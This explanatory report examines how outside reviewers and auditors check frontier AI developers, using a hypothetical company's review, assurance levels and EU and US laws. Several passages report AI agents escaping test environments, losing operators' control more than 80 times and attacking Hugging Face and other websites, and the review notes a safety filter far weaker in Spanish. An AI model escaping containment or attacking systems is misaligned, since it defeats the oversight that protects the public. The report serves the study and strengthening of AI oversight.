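Homewood and colleagues discuss problems with inviting independent reviewers, including leaks and costs. They cite a study that found 247 cyber incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Supervised reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens reduce the risk of leaks. A developer can save time by running an internal review beforehand and appointing one person to deal with the reviewers.

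Reviewers can also reach the wrong result. One who hopes to keep a large client, or who sells it other services, may pass a company that should have failed, and one who misunderstands the evidence may fail a company that did nothing wrong.

Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or think that speaking would break a confidentiality agreement. If a release would raise the company's value and everyone shares in the reward, a whole team may prefer to stay silent. The company also faces a legal risk, because a record that it knew of a harm and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help employees speak freely, as does telling them clearly what they are allowed to say.

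Vague commitments cause a different problem, because a reviewer cannot show that a company broke a promise that it "may" do something. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as speculative, and Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts before its final decisions. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that oblige the company to take a stated action when a stated event occurs.

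### The review at Larkfield

A year after the compliance review described earlier, Larkfield invites a fuller one. It chooses the more ambitious package and adds access to system logs and the right to test the filter. An accounting firm leads the work with help from an evaluation firm. Larkfield has several models in public use, all of them above its biological threshold. Before the review starts, Larkfield's staff turn the three commitments into ten controls. The first five cover testing, the next three the safeguards, and the last two the chief risk officer's signature.

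| Control | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff keep a complete list of released models | Public release notes and server records | Met |
| 2. Staff finish every dangerous-capability test before release | Dated test results and the release log | Met |
| 3. The released version is the one staff tested | Digital fingerprints of both files | Met |
| 4. Safety staff have five working days to study the results before the release decision | Dated emails and interviews | Met |
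| 5. Staff repeat the tests at least every six months after release | Dated results for each model | Failed |
| 6. The filter runs on every public version of the model | Server records for random days, and the reviewers' own requests | Met |
| 7. The filter blocks dangerous biology requests | The reviewers' own requests in several languages | Could not determine |
| 8. No employee can open the weights alone | The access log, and one employee's attempt while a reviewer watches | Met |
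| 9. The chief risk officer signs before each release | Signed decisions and the release log | Met |
| 10. She has the full test results when she signs | Emails and an interview with her | Met |

Larkfield's framework does not mention five working days. The company added the fourth control because a test is of little use if nobody has time to think about the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how developers report their tests, says developers should state how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before release. It notes that before some past releases, teams had only hours or days.

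The fifth control fails because staff retested one model seven weeks after the end-of-March deadline. The reviewers learn from interviews that the same four people were busy testing the next model. The scores had not changed, so the delay probably did no harm, but Larkfield broke a clear promise and will do so again unless it hires more testers. Under the minimalist package, the accounting firm would have seen a policy that requires tests every six months and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

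The seventh control is harder to assess. When the evaluation firm sends 100 dangerous requests, the filter blocks 96 in English but only 31 in Spanish. The framework doesn't define a dangerous request or set a minimum block rate, so the reviewers can't tell whether the control passes. If they chose a rate themselves, they would be judging whether the safeguard is good enough, which is the job of an adequacy review. They report that they could not determine compliance and recommend that Larkfield add a definition and a minimum rate to its framework.

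When Larkfield can release its next model depends on what it agreed to beforehand. If it didn't promise to delay releases, it can release the model on schedule. If it named retesting as a key area, it must first show that it has enough testers. If it promised to comply in every area, the release must also wait for a standard for the filter. Larkfield could write that standard quickly and set it as low as it liked.

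How much the public learns about this depends on what Larkfield discloses. If it discloses nothing, nobody outside will know that a review took place. If it says only that an independent firm has reviewed its compliance, many readers will assume that it passed. If it also gives the overall result, they will learn that Larkfield met eight of ten controls, but not which two it missed.

Readers of a summary report would learn that Larkfield retested a model late and that the reviewers could not assess the filter. A detailed report would add the length of the delay, the shortage of testers and the company's plan to hire more. Larkfield would probably remove the filter's results for each language, with some justification, because they would show an attacker which language to use. It could give those figures to a government agency in confidence. The public is unlikely to hear about the filter's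 weakness in Spanish under any of the four options, although that weakness matters far more for safety than the late test.

### Reviews that a developer can narrow or end

Larkfield agreed to all of this, but next year it could cancel the review, hire a friendlier firm or withhold permission to test the filter.

Developers have used this kind of control over outside model tests, which rest on similar voluntary agreements. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government.

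Reviewers can also get access but be unable to complete the important test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the same institute could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. That is a little harsh if outsiders did the confirming, but the public still heard about their findings from OpenAI.

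A developer's control over what reviewers publish is harder to see. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR stated this at the top of its post. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything, but readers can't check whether it did.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipate the objection and largely accept it. They write that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny, so they want developers to give up part of that control. Because they do not expect goodwill to be enough, they advise policymakers to mandate secure access for qualified reviewers, protect those who search in good faith, and stop companies from imposing unreasonable non-disclosure terms. They add that scrutiny has an effect only if it changes decisions, which may require giving regulators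 and the public more power over developers.

Homewood and colleagues put more trust in what a developer can do voluntarily. It can announce a review schedule, so that people will notice a missed review. It can also specify before the review which failures will delay which actions, and let the reviewer write the public summary. They also argue that early reviews give everyone practice and prepare developers for future regulation. They call for research into how governments could make these reviews compulsory.

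These measures make it more embarrassing for a developer to back out, which may be enough for a company that depends on the trust of large customers or regulators. They have no effect on a company that never invites reviewers, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason not to invite them. The public may therefore learn mostly about the developers that are least in need of checking. Voluntary reviews are still useful because somebody has to find out which controls can be tested and which records reviewers need, and that is easiest with a willing developer.

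A willing developer could also make the agreement harder to escape. Larkfield might sign a three-year contract that allows the reviewers to publish their summary without its approval and to announce any cut in their access. But Larkfield would still write its own framework, so it could weaken its commitments each year, and an accurate review would still find that it had kept them.

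## The view that a profession of licensed private auditors should do the checking

Larkfield chose its reviewers, negotiated what they could see and decided how much the public would learn. A company that publishes financial accounts also picks its auditor, but other bodies decide who may practise and how auditors must do their work. Supporters of an audit profession for frontier AI want similar rules, so that a review no longer depends on terms each developer negotiates for itself.

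Miles Brundage, one of the main supporters of this view, worked at OpenAI for seven years, mostly on policy, and left in October 2024. He told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits and studies how to do them but does not plan to sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he published at the same time with 47 co-authors, makes a detailed case for the profession. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business if audits became normal.

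Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who works for several developers can find a weakness at one and look for it at the others. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Audits would also help careful developers, who now pay for safety work while rivals spend less and make the same claims.

Supporters of this view would leave most of the checking to private firms and nonprofits, both to keep any one institution from holding all the power over AI and because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish those who were negligent.

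### What an audit would cover

Suppose an auditor tests Larkfield's public model, correctly finds that the filter works and calls the company safe. The company may still be unsafe. Larkfield's engineers may be using a stronger, unreleased model without any filter. One large customer may have a version with looser restrictions. A user may split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps that the filter lets through. Or someone may steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Brundage and colleagues call the auditor's mistake an abstraction error, which means judging a whole company by one part of it. They note that at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

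Supporters of this view want auditors to examine a developer's unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of it. If a developer cannot explain what a tenth of its computers did last month, it may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about, or it may just keep poor records. To understand how the developer makes decisions, the auditor would read release checklists and minutes, and ask staff whether anyone had pressed them to approve a model early.

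The dangers in scope are misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security failures, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Developers' own policies only partly cover the last group, and SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act do not cover it at all.

For each danger, the auditor would verify the developer's claims and then compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The last comparison would let her criticise a developer that had promised too little. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria, so she would have to rely heavily on her own judgement.

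### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A clean report from an auditor who spent three weeks at a company, for example, deserves less confidence than one from an auditor who spent three years there. The levels rate the audit, not the developer, so an audit at the highest level could still find that the developer's safeguards are poor.

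At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor usually spends a few weeks on one system. She queries several versions of the model through an online interface, with the filters on and off, and can read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. She also sees an organisation chart and interviews key staff, but takes most of what Larkfield tells her on trust. If she finds nothing, readers may conclude that the system showed no glaring problem in the time and with the access she had. Her audit doesn't establish that staff follow the written policies or that none of Larkfield's other models is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call this an audit.

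AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor gets samples of the training and testing logs, unredacted safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff from several departments. She repeats some of Larkfield's tests, so she could discover that a filter reported to fail 2 per cent of the time actually fails 20 per cent of the time. She also checks that the model she examines is the one the public uses. She still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her. Readers can conclude that Larkfield followed its procedures in the areas she examined, but not that it has no hidden models.

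At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor works at the company for years and is paid by someone other than the developer. She can examine any system or decision, including the weights and the training data, and she follows major decisions as staff make them. She no longer assumes that Larkfield is honest, but she does assume that her monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Readers may conclude that she would have found most concealment, including a major secret training run. But a reader who believes that Larkfield would cheat at every opportunity still could not rely on her report when the stakes were very high.

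At AAL-4, or very high assurance, the auditors assume that a determined, well-funded developer will cheat wherever it can. Several independent teams work continuously, inspect buildings without warning, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Readers of the audit may conclude that the auditors would catch even a fairly small secret training run, though perhaps not a completely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level if they ever agreed on common safety standards.

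| Level | Time | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

These estimates date from January 2026 and are very uncertain. The last two dates also assume that heavy investment begins soon.

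Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 in the near term, and suggest that "leading" might mean having come within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. One of the hardest problems is confirming that a company has shown auditors everything. At Larkfield, auditors would have to rule out an employee leaving with the weights on a USB stick. Tracking every use of the company's computers would reduce what auditors could miss, but the methods need more research. Until they work, audits can expose carelessness and some false claims, but would probably miss the kind of deliberate concealment that the tobacco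 industry practised.

### Demand without a legal duty

Brundage and colleagues hope that several groups, most obviously customers, will push developers towards audits even where no law requires them. A hospital cannot inspect a developer itself, so it may prefer one that has passed an audit. Manufacturers of electrical goods already pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to test their products when buyers avoid those without a trusted certificate.

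Insurers could also push for audits. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they find the risk hard to estimate. Audits would give them comparable information about developers, and they could then offer better terms to companies that use audited models. Early cyber insurance struggled until standard security assessments supplied that kind of data. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, already writes its own standards. It has donated to AVERI, and Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards.

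Investors have a similar interest, particularly if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If a model caused a disaster and the share price collapsed, shareholders could sue a company that had never let an auditor assess the risk. Governments are also large customers, and could refuse to buy AI for health care or defence unless the developer had passed an audit at a stated level.

Legislators could also offer audited developers some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this, warning that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that good practice could not have prevented. They are more willing to protect auditors, who might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue them over an unfavourable report.

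Most of these incentives are still predictions, and the rush for evaluators in autumn 2026 had other causes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes evaluators as working in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. Then, after AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests, the heads of leading companies promised to accept outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Insurers and customers may become more important later, but they will have little influence over a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling to businesses. Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets alone will lead every developer to accept audits.

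### Private bodies with a government licence

Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, wants the government to set the goals and private bodies to do the checking. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher who opposes the idea, describes how it would work in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set standards for outcomes and license independent verification organisations. A developer that chose to join the scheme would need a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return would gain partial protection from some lawsuits. A verification organisation that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. In September 2026, California enacted standards for such organisations, along with a registry of evaluators.

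The government might decide, for example, that no model may give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. One verification organisation might ask Larkfield to run trials with volunteers, while another might insist on a stronger filter. Larkfield could choose either organisation, but the government would set the goal, so Larkfield could no longer pass by promising very little.

Freedman argues that this division of labour would protect technical findings from political pressure. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea, regulatory markets, in which a developer's private regulator could also impose penalties. Brundage and colleagues explain that under such proposals, a government decides how much risk is acceptable and private bodies find efficient ways to stay below that level. Legislators would also have less to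 keep up to date. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete.

Scholl thinks competition would reward the verification organisations that worked fastest and charged least. Credit-rating agencies also had government approval, and before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid them to rate bundles of loans. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to another. Strict agencies would have lost customers at once, whereas the penalties for lax ones came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately spared large accounting firms because so few remain, which suggests governments might also hesitate to withdraw a verification organisation's licence.

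His objection is particularly serious for rare disasters. A careless verification organisation and a strict one would have the same record until the first disaster, so a government would have to inspect their work to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to inspect auditors' work, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine or disqualify anyone whose work was poor. It would need inspectors about as skilled as the auditors, and such people are scarce.

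### Too few auditors

At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20 staff, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. According to Kahn, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted in order to employ 14 people for two years.

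Donations have paid for much of the auditing work so far, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this support unpredictable and insufficient. But the audits would be cheap by the industry's standards. At $1 million each, the bottom of the estimated range, AAL-2 audits of all twelve developers with safety frameworks would cost slightly less than AVERI's two-year budget. Finding qualified auditors is harder, because few people understand both the technology and corporate governance, and developers often hire those who do.

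Brundage and colleagues propose building "dream teams" of auditors. One might include staff from an accounting firm, specialists who test security by trying to break into computer systems, people from an AI safety nonprofit and an academic. They would also train graduate students and professors for part-time audit work, and accredit auditors by speciality, such as biosecurity. They believe that, with these people, the field could probably cover most developers at the lower levels, but could not meet demand if every developer sought the highest levels. They also warn that demand could grow too quickly, since auditors with impossible deadlines will cut corners.

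### Standards written by the industry

Evaluators have started to agree on common rules. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI and three other organisations, all from the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI* and wants a more detailed one that would specify, for instance, when a developer should tell auditors how it trained a model.

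Governments are also working on standards. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI expects the guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluation.

But the developers are also writing standards for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has published practices for outside assessments, to be used "where appropriate", which leaves much to each company's discretion. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly and develop standards together. The accord doesn't name any auditors or specify in detail what they must test, so Larkfield and its rivals could easily settle on tests they already pass.

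Brundage and colleagues would give governments the final say over the new oversight body's standards. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove them. This is a good answer in principle, but the body would need new laws in the main countries, which could take years. In the meantime, the standards will come largely from developers and from evaluators who need the developers' permission to do their work.

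### Certificates that outlast the facts

Suppose an auditor passes Larkfield in March. In April engineers loosen the filter because it has been blocking students' biology homework, and in December the company is still showing customers the March certificate. Even if the filter had not changed, a single test would be limited evidence. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can answer the same question differently by chance, so evaluators have to repeat their tests.

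Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to lapse when one of them changes significantly. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, like governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. Aviation approvals already work partly this way, since an airline or manufacturer that no longer meets the requirements has to apply to change its certificate.

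But AI developers change their products far more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change should cancel a certificate. Larkfield would hardly ever have a valid certificate if every adjustment counted, but if only new models counted, the loosened filter would go unnoticed. The auditor could set a limit in advance, so that the certificate lapsed whenever the filter blocked fewer than 90 per cent of dangerous requests in any major language. This would catch the April change only if someone kept running the tests.

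## The view that the law should require outside checks

Even with a limit written into its certificate, Larkfield could stop the tests or ignore a bad result. An auditor who has only a contract can complain, resign or publish whatever the contract allows. Supporters of a legal duty want auditors to have access that the developer cannot withdraw, and want their findings to have consequences.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies made this case to the Senate in September 2026. They called the latest voluntary promises a step forward but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent and to let the government set the safety standards.

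When Anthropic declined to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the institute had no way to insist. A reviewer acting under a statute could demand the model, and a developer that refused could face a fine. Likewise, Larkfield's reviewers could only recommend a clearer standard after seeing the filter block just 31 of 100 dangerous requests in Spanish. A regulator with the right powers could order the company to repair the filter, or take the model off the market until it did.

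A legal duty also covers developers that would never invite a reviewer.

Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out. During an investigation by California's attorney general, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

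### Four ways outside checks can relate to regulation

Voluntary outside checks can substitute for regulation. If Larkfield and its rivals all hire auditors, legislators may decide no law is needed. This arrangement is quick and cheap, but it lasts only as long as the companies keep paying for audits and accepting the results.

An outside check can also give a regulator information. Larkfield's auditor reports that staff retested a model seven weeks late, and an official decides whether the delay matters. The regulator gets expertise it might not be able to hire, but the report achieves nothing if nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

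A favourable report can be a condition of something the developer wants, such as permission to release a model or protection from certain lawsuits. This gives the reviewer power over the developer, but it also makes her mistakes more serious. A wrong decision could hold up a harmless product for months or protect a careless company in court.

Finally, a report can serve as evidence in enforcement. If Larkfield tells customers it has kept every commitment and the auditor's file shows otherwise, a prosecutor can use the file to prove the statement was false. But staff may become more guarded with an auditor whose notes could end up in court.

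One audit can serve several of these purposes. When a law requires audits to inform a regulator, those audits will usually also produce evidence for enforcement.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These developers must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require them to have outsiders do the testing.

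That requirement is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign and then use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to the tests their own staff run. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

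The second exception is reasonable given how scarce evaluators are, but it may apply most often where outside testing is most needed. Few people can judge how much a model could help with biological weapons, so a developer could search honestly, find nobody and go ahead without outside testing.

The developer picks the evaluators and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer chose those evaluators, or why it used none. The outside check therefore mainly informs the regulator. Developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must still comply with the Act but can do so by other means.

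Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access.

No other law described here comes as close to providing a reviewer whom the developer can neither choose nor dismiss. But the Commission does not have to examine every model, and one that attracts no suspicion may never be examined. The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

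### The American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Fortune, 2026), but it does not require them to hire a reviewer. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report that accompanies a new model must say how far outside evaluators were involved. Larkfield could comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, whether or not an outsider has checked the information.

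New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law makes an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, responsible for implementing it. The Senate also publishes the text of a separate Assembly bill on third-party verifiers, whom developers would engage to check compliance with their own frameworks.

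Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315 will require annual compliance audits from 2028. The results will be informative and may also serve as evidence, but Larkfield could pass every year with a filter that hardly works in Spanish.

Two other California laws, enacted in September 2026, cover the reviewers. SB 813 sets standards for private verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Neither requires developers to use a reviewer. But the laws could make it easier to require audits later, or to make legal protection conditional on a certificate, because either policy would need a way to identify qualified reviewers.

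### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Trahan's office, counts fine-tuning and other substantial modifications toward that limit along with the original training, so a developer could not stay under it by splitting the work into stages.

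The bill divides developers by size. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a large developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, says large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it.

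Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the organisation would continually assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. No American law yet requires this kind of adequacy review.

The developer would still choose the organisation, but only from those that the Commerce Department had licensed. An earlier draft put the director of CAISI, a federal AI centre, in charge of licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill creates a new under secretary to do this. It also provides for emergency restrictions when a catastrophe appears imminent, so a reviewer's warning could lead quickly to government action.

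The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it was unclear what form their AI legislation would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The duties compared

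The table leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate reviewers. Although the White House accord is not a law, the table includes it because its signatories also promised to use outside auditors.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who picks the reviewer | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models above about 10²⁵ operations; signatories only, for the code | The model's risks; the Commission can also check compliance with the Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The EU's AI Office |
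| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | The developer's own framework | The developer | Outsiders may get a redacted version |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | No outside check required | The developer, if it wants one | The public learns how far outsiders were involved |
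| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | No outside check required | The developer, if it wants one | No reviewer's report required |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Large and very large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The developer's own framework; for very large developers, also whether it keeps risk acceptably low | The developer, from licensed organisations for the second check | The Commerce Department would oversee the licensed organisations |
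| White House accord | Six companies | No detailed standard | Each company | A committee of the company's board |

The possible fines also differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general or participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The AI Act allows up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

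California could demand at most $1 million for Larkfield's late retest, which was one violation. If a court treated the seven weeks as one continuing violation, the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $49 million. If Larkfield's turnover were $2 billion a year, the European limit would be $60 million, although a late test would count only if it also broke one of the EU AI Act's own duties. A fine of $1 million would have little effect on a company of that size, and it might cost less than hiring the extra testers.

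### Governments as reviewers

A government can also do the reviewing itself. The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff than most private evaluators, but it depends on developers' consent. CAISI, its American counterpart, is in a similar position. A commerce secretary created it, and the June draft would have given it a basis in law, according to the Washington Examiner. The EU's AI Office has the powers that the British and American bodies lack.

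Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, contrasts his plan with the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most reviews to a market of licensed private reviewers.

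A government reviewer does not depend on fees from the developer and can use classified intelligence about who might try to build a weapon. But an administration that wants faster development could cut the reviewer's budget, replace its director, or tell officials not to use their legal powers. When developers grant access voluntarily, staff at a government institute at least learn how to test these models, which they would need to know if a legislature later gave them the power to require access.

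### How a promise becomes binding

A developer that breaks a purely voluntary commitment does not necessarily break a law. SB 53 changes this by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises a retest every six months and one retest is late. The delay is a violation. If Larkfield then announces that it has complied in full, the announcement can be a second violation, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

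The ban on false statements extends beyond the framework to what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk. A confident but false claim in a blog post or interview could therefore create liability even if the framework did not address the subject.

Older consumer law can have a similar effect without mentioning AI. If a company attracts customers with a misleading description of its safeguards, a state can sue over the description. The state does not have to show that the company was required to have those safeguards.

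Someone still has to find out that a developer's statement was false. SB 53 does not provide for an auditor, so California depends on incident reports, employee complaints and its own investigations. An annual audit such as the one in Illinois would give California regular evidence, if it could obtain the auditor's findings.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws on its first page, neither of which was written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a whole community.

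The unfair competition claim depends partly on what OpenAI said about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments that they could not escape. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections while it trained and tested its models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

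Outsiders could not have checked that last allegation from published documents. The state says it had trouble checking too. The complaint says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had not stonewalled and had briefed the attorney general's office several times, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. He also said OpenAI had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He said the suit appeared to single out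 OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified.

No court has ruled on whether the assurances were misleading, whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack or whether its testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the more than 80 incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

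California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could also count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

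Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow notes that the public may not get that account if the parties settle first.

The case supports the argument for legal powers, since a state can ask a court for documents that a voluntary reviewer might never see. But California is asking for them months after the attack. If the law had required developers to admit reviewers regularly, the reviewers might have found weak monitoring before the attack, but only if they had examined the test environment.

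Private groups can use the same consumer law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out a suit that four nonprofits prepared in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the clearest current example of outside checks as a substitute for regulation. The signatories promised to strengthen their internal controls, use an external auditor, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports.

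On paper this is more than SB 53 requires, since that law lets a developer do without outside checks. But the accord is voluntary. Congress did not pass it, and it gives no agency the power to inspect a company or fine one that fails to appoint an auditor. A signatory could hire a firm for a week, give it little access and still say it had an external auditor. The president could criticise that company in public but could not take it to court for breaking the accord.

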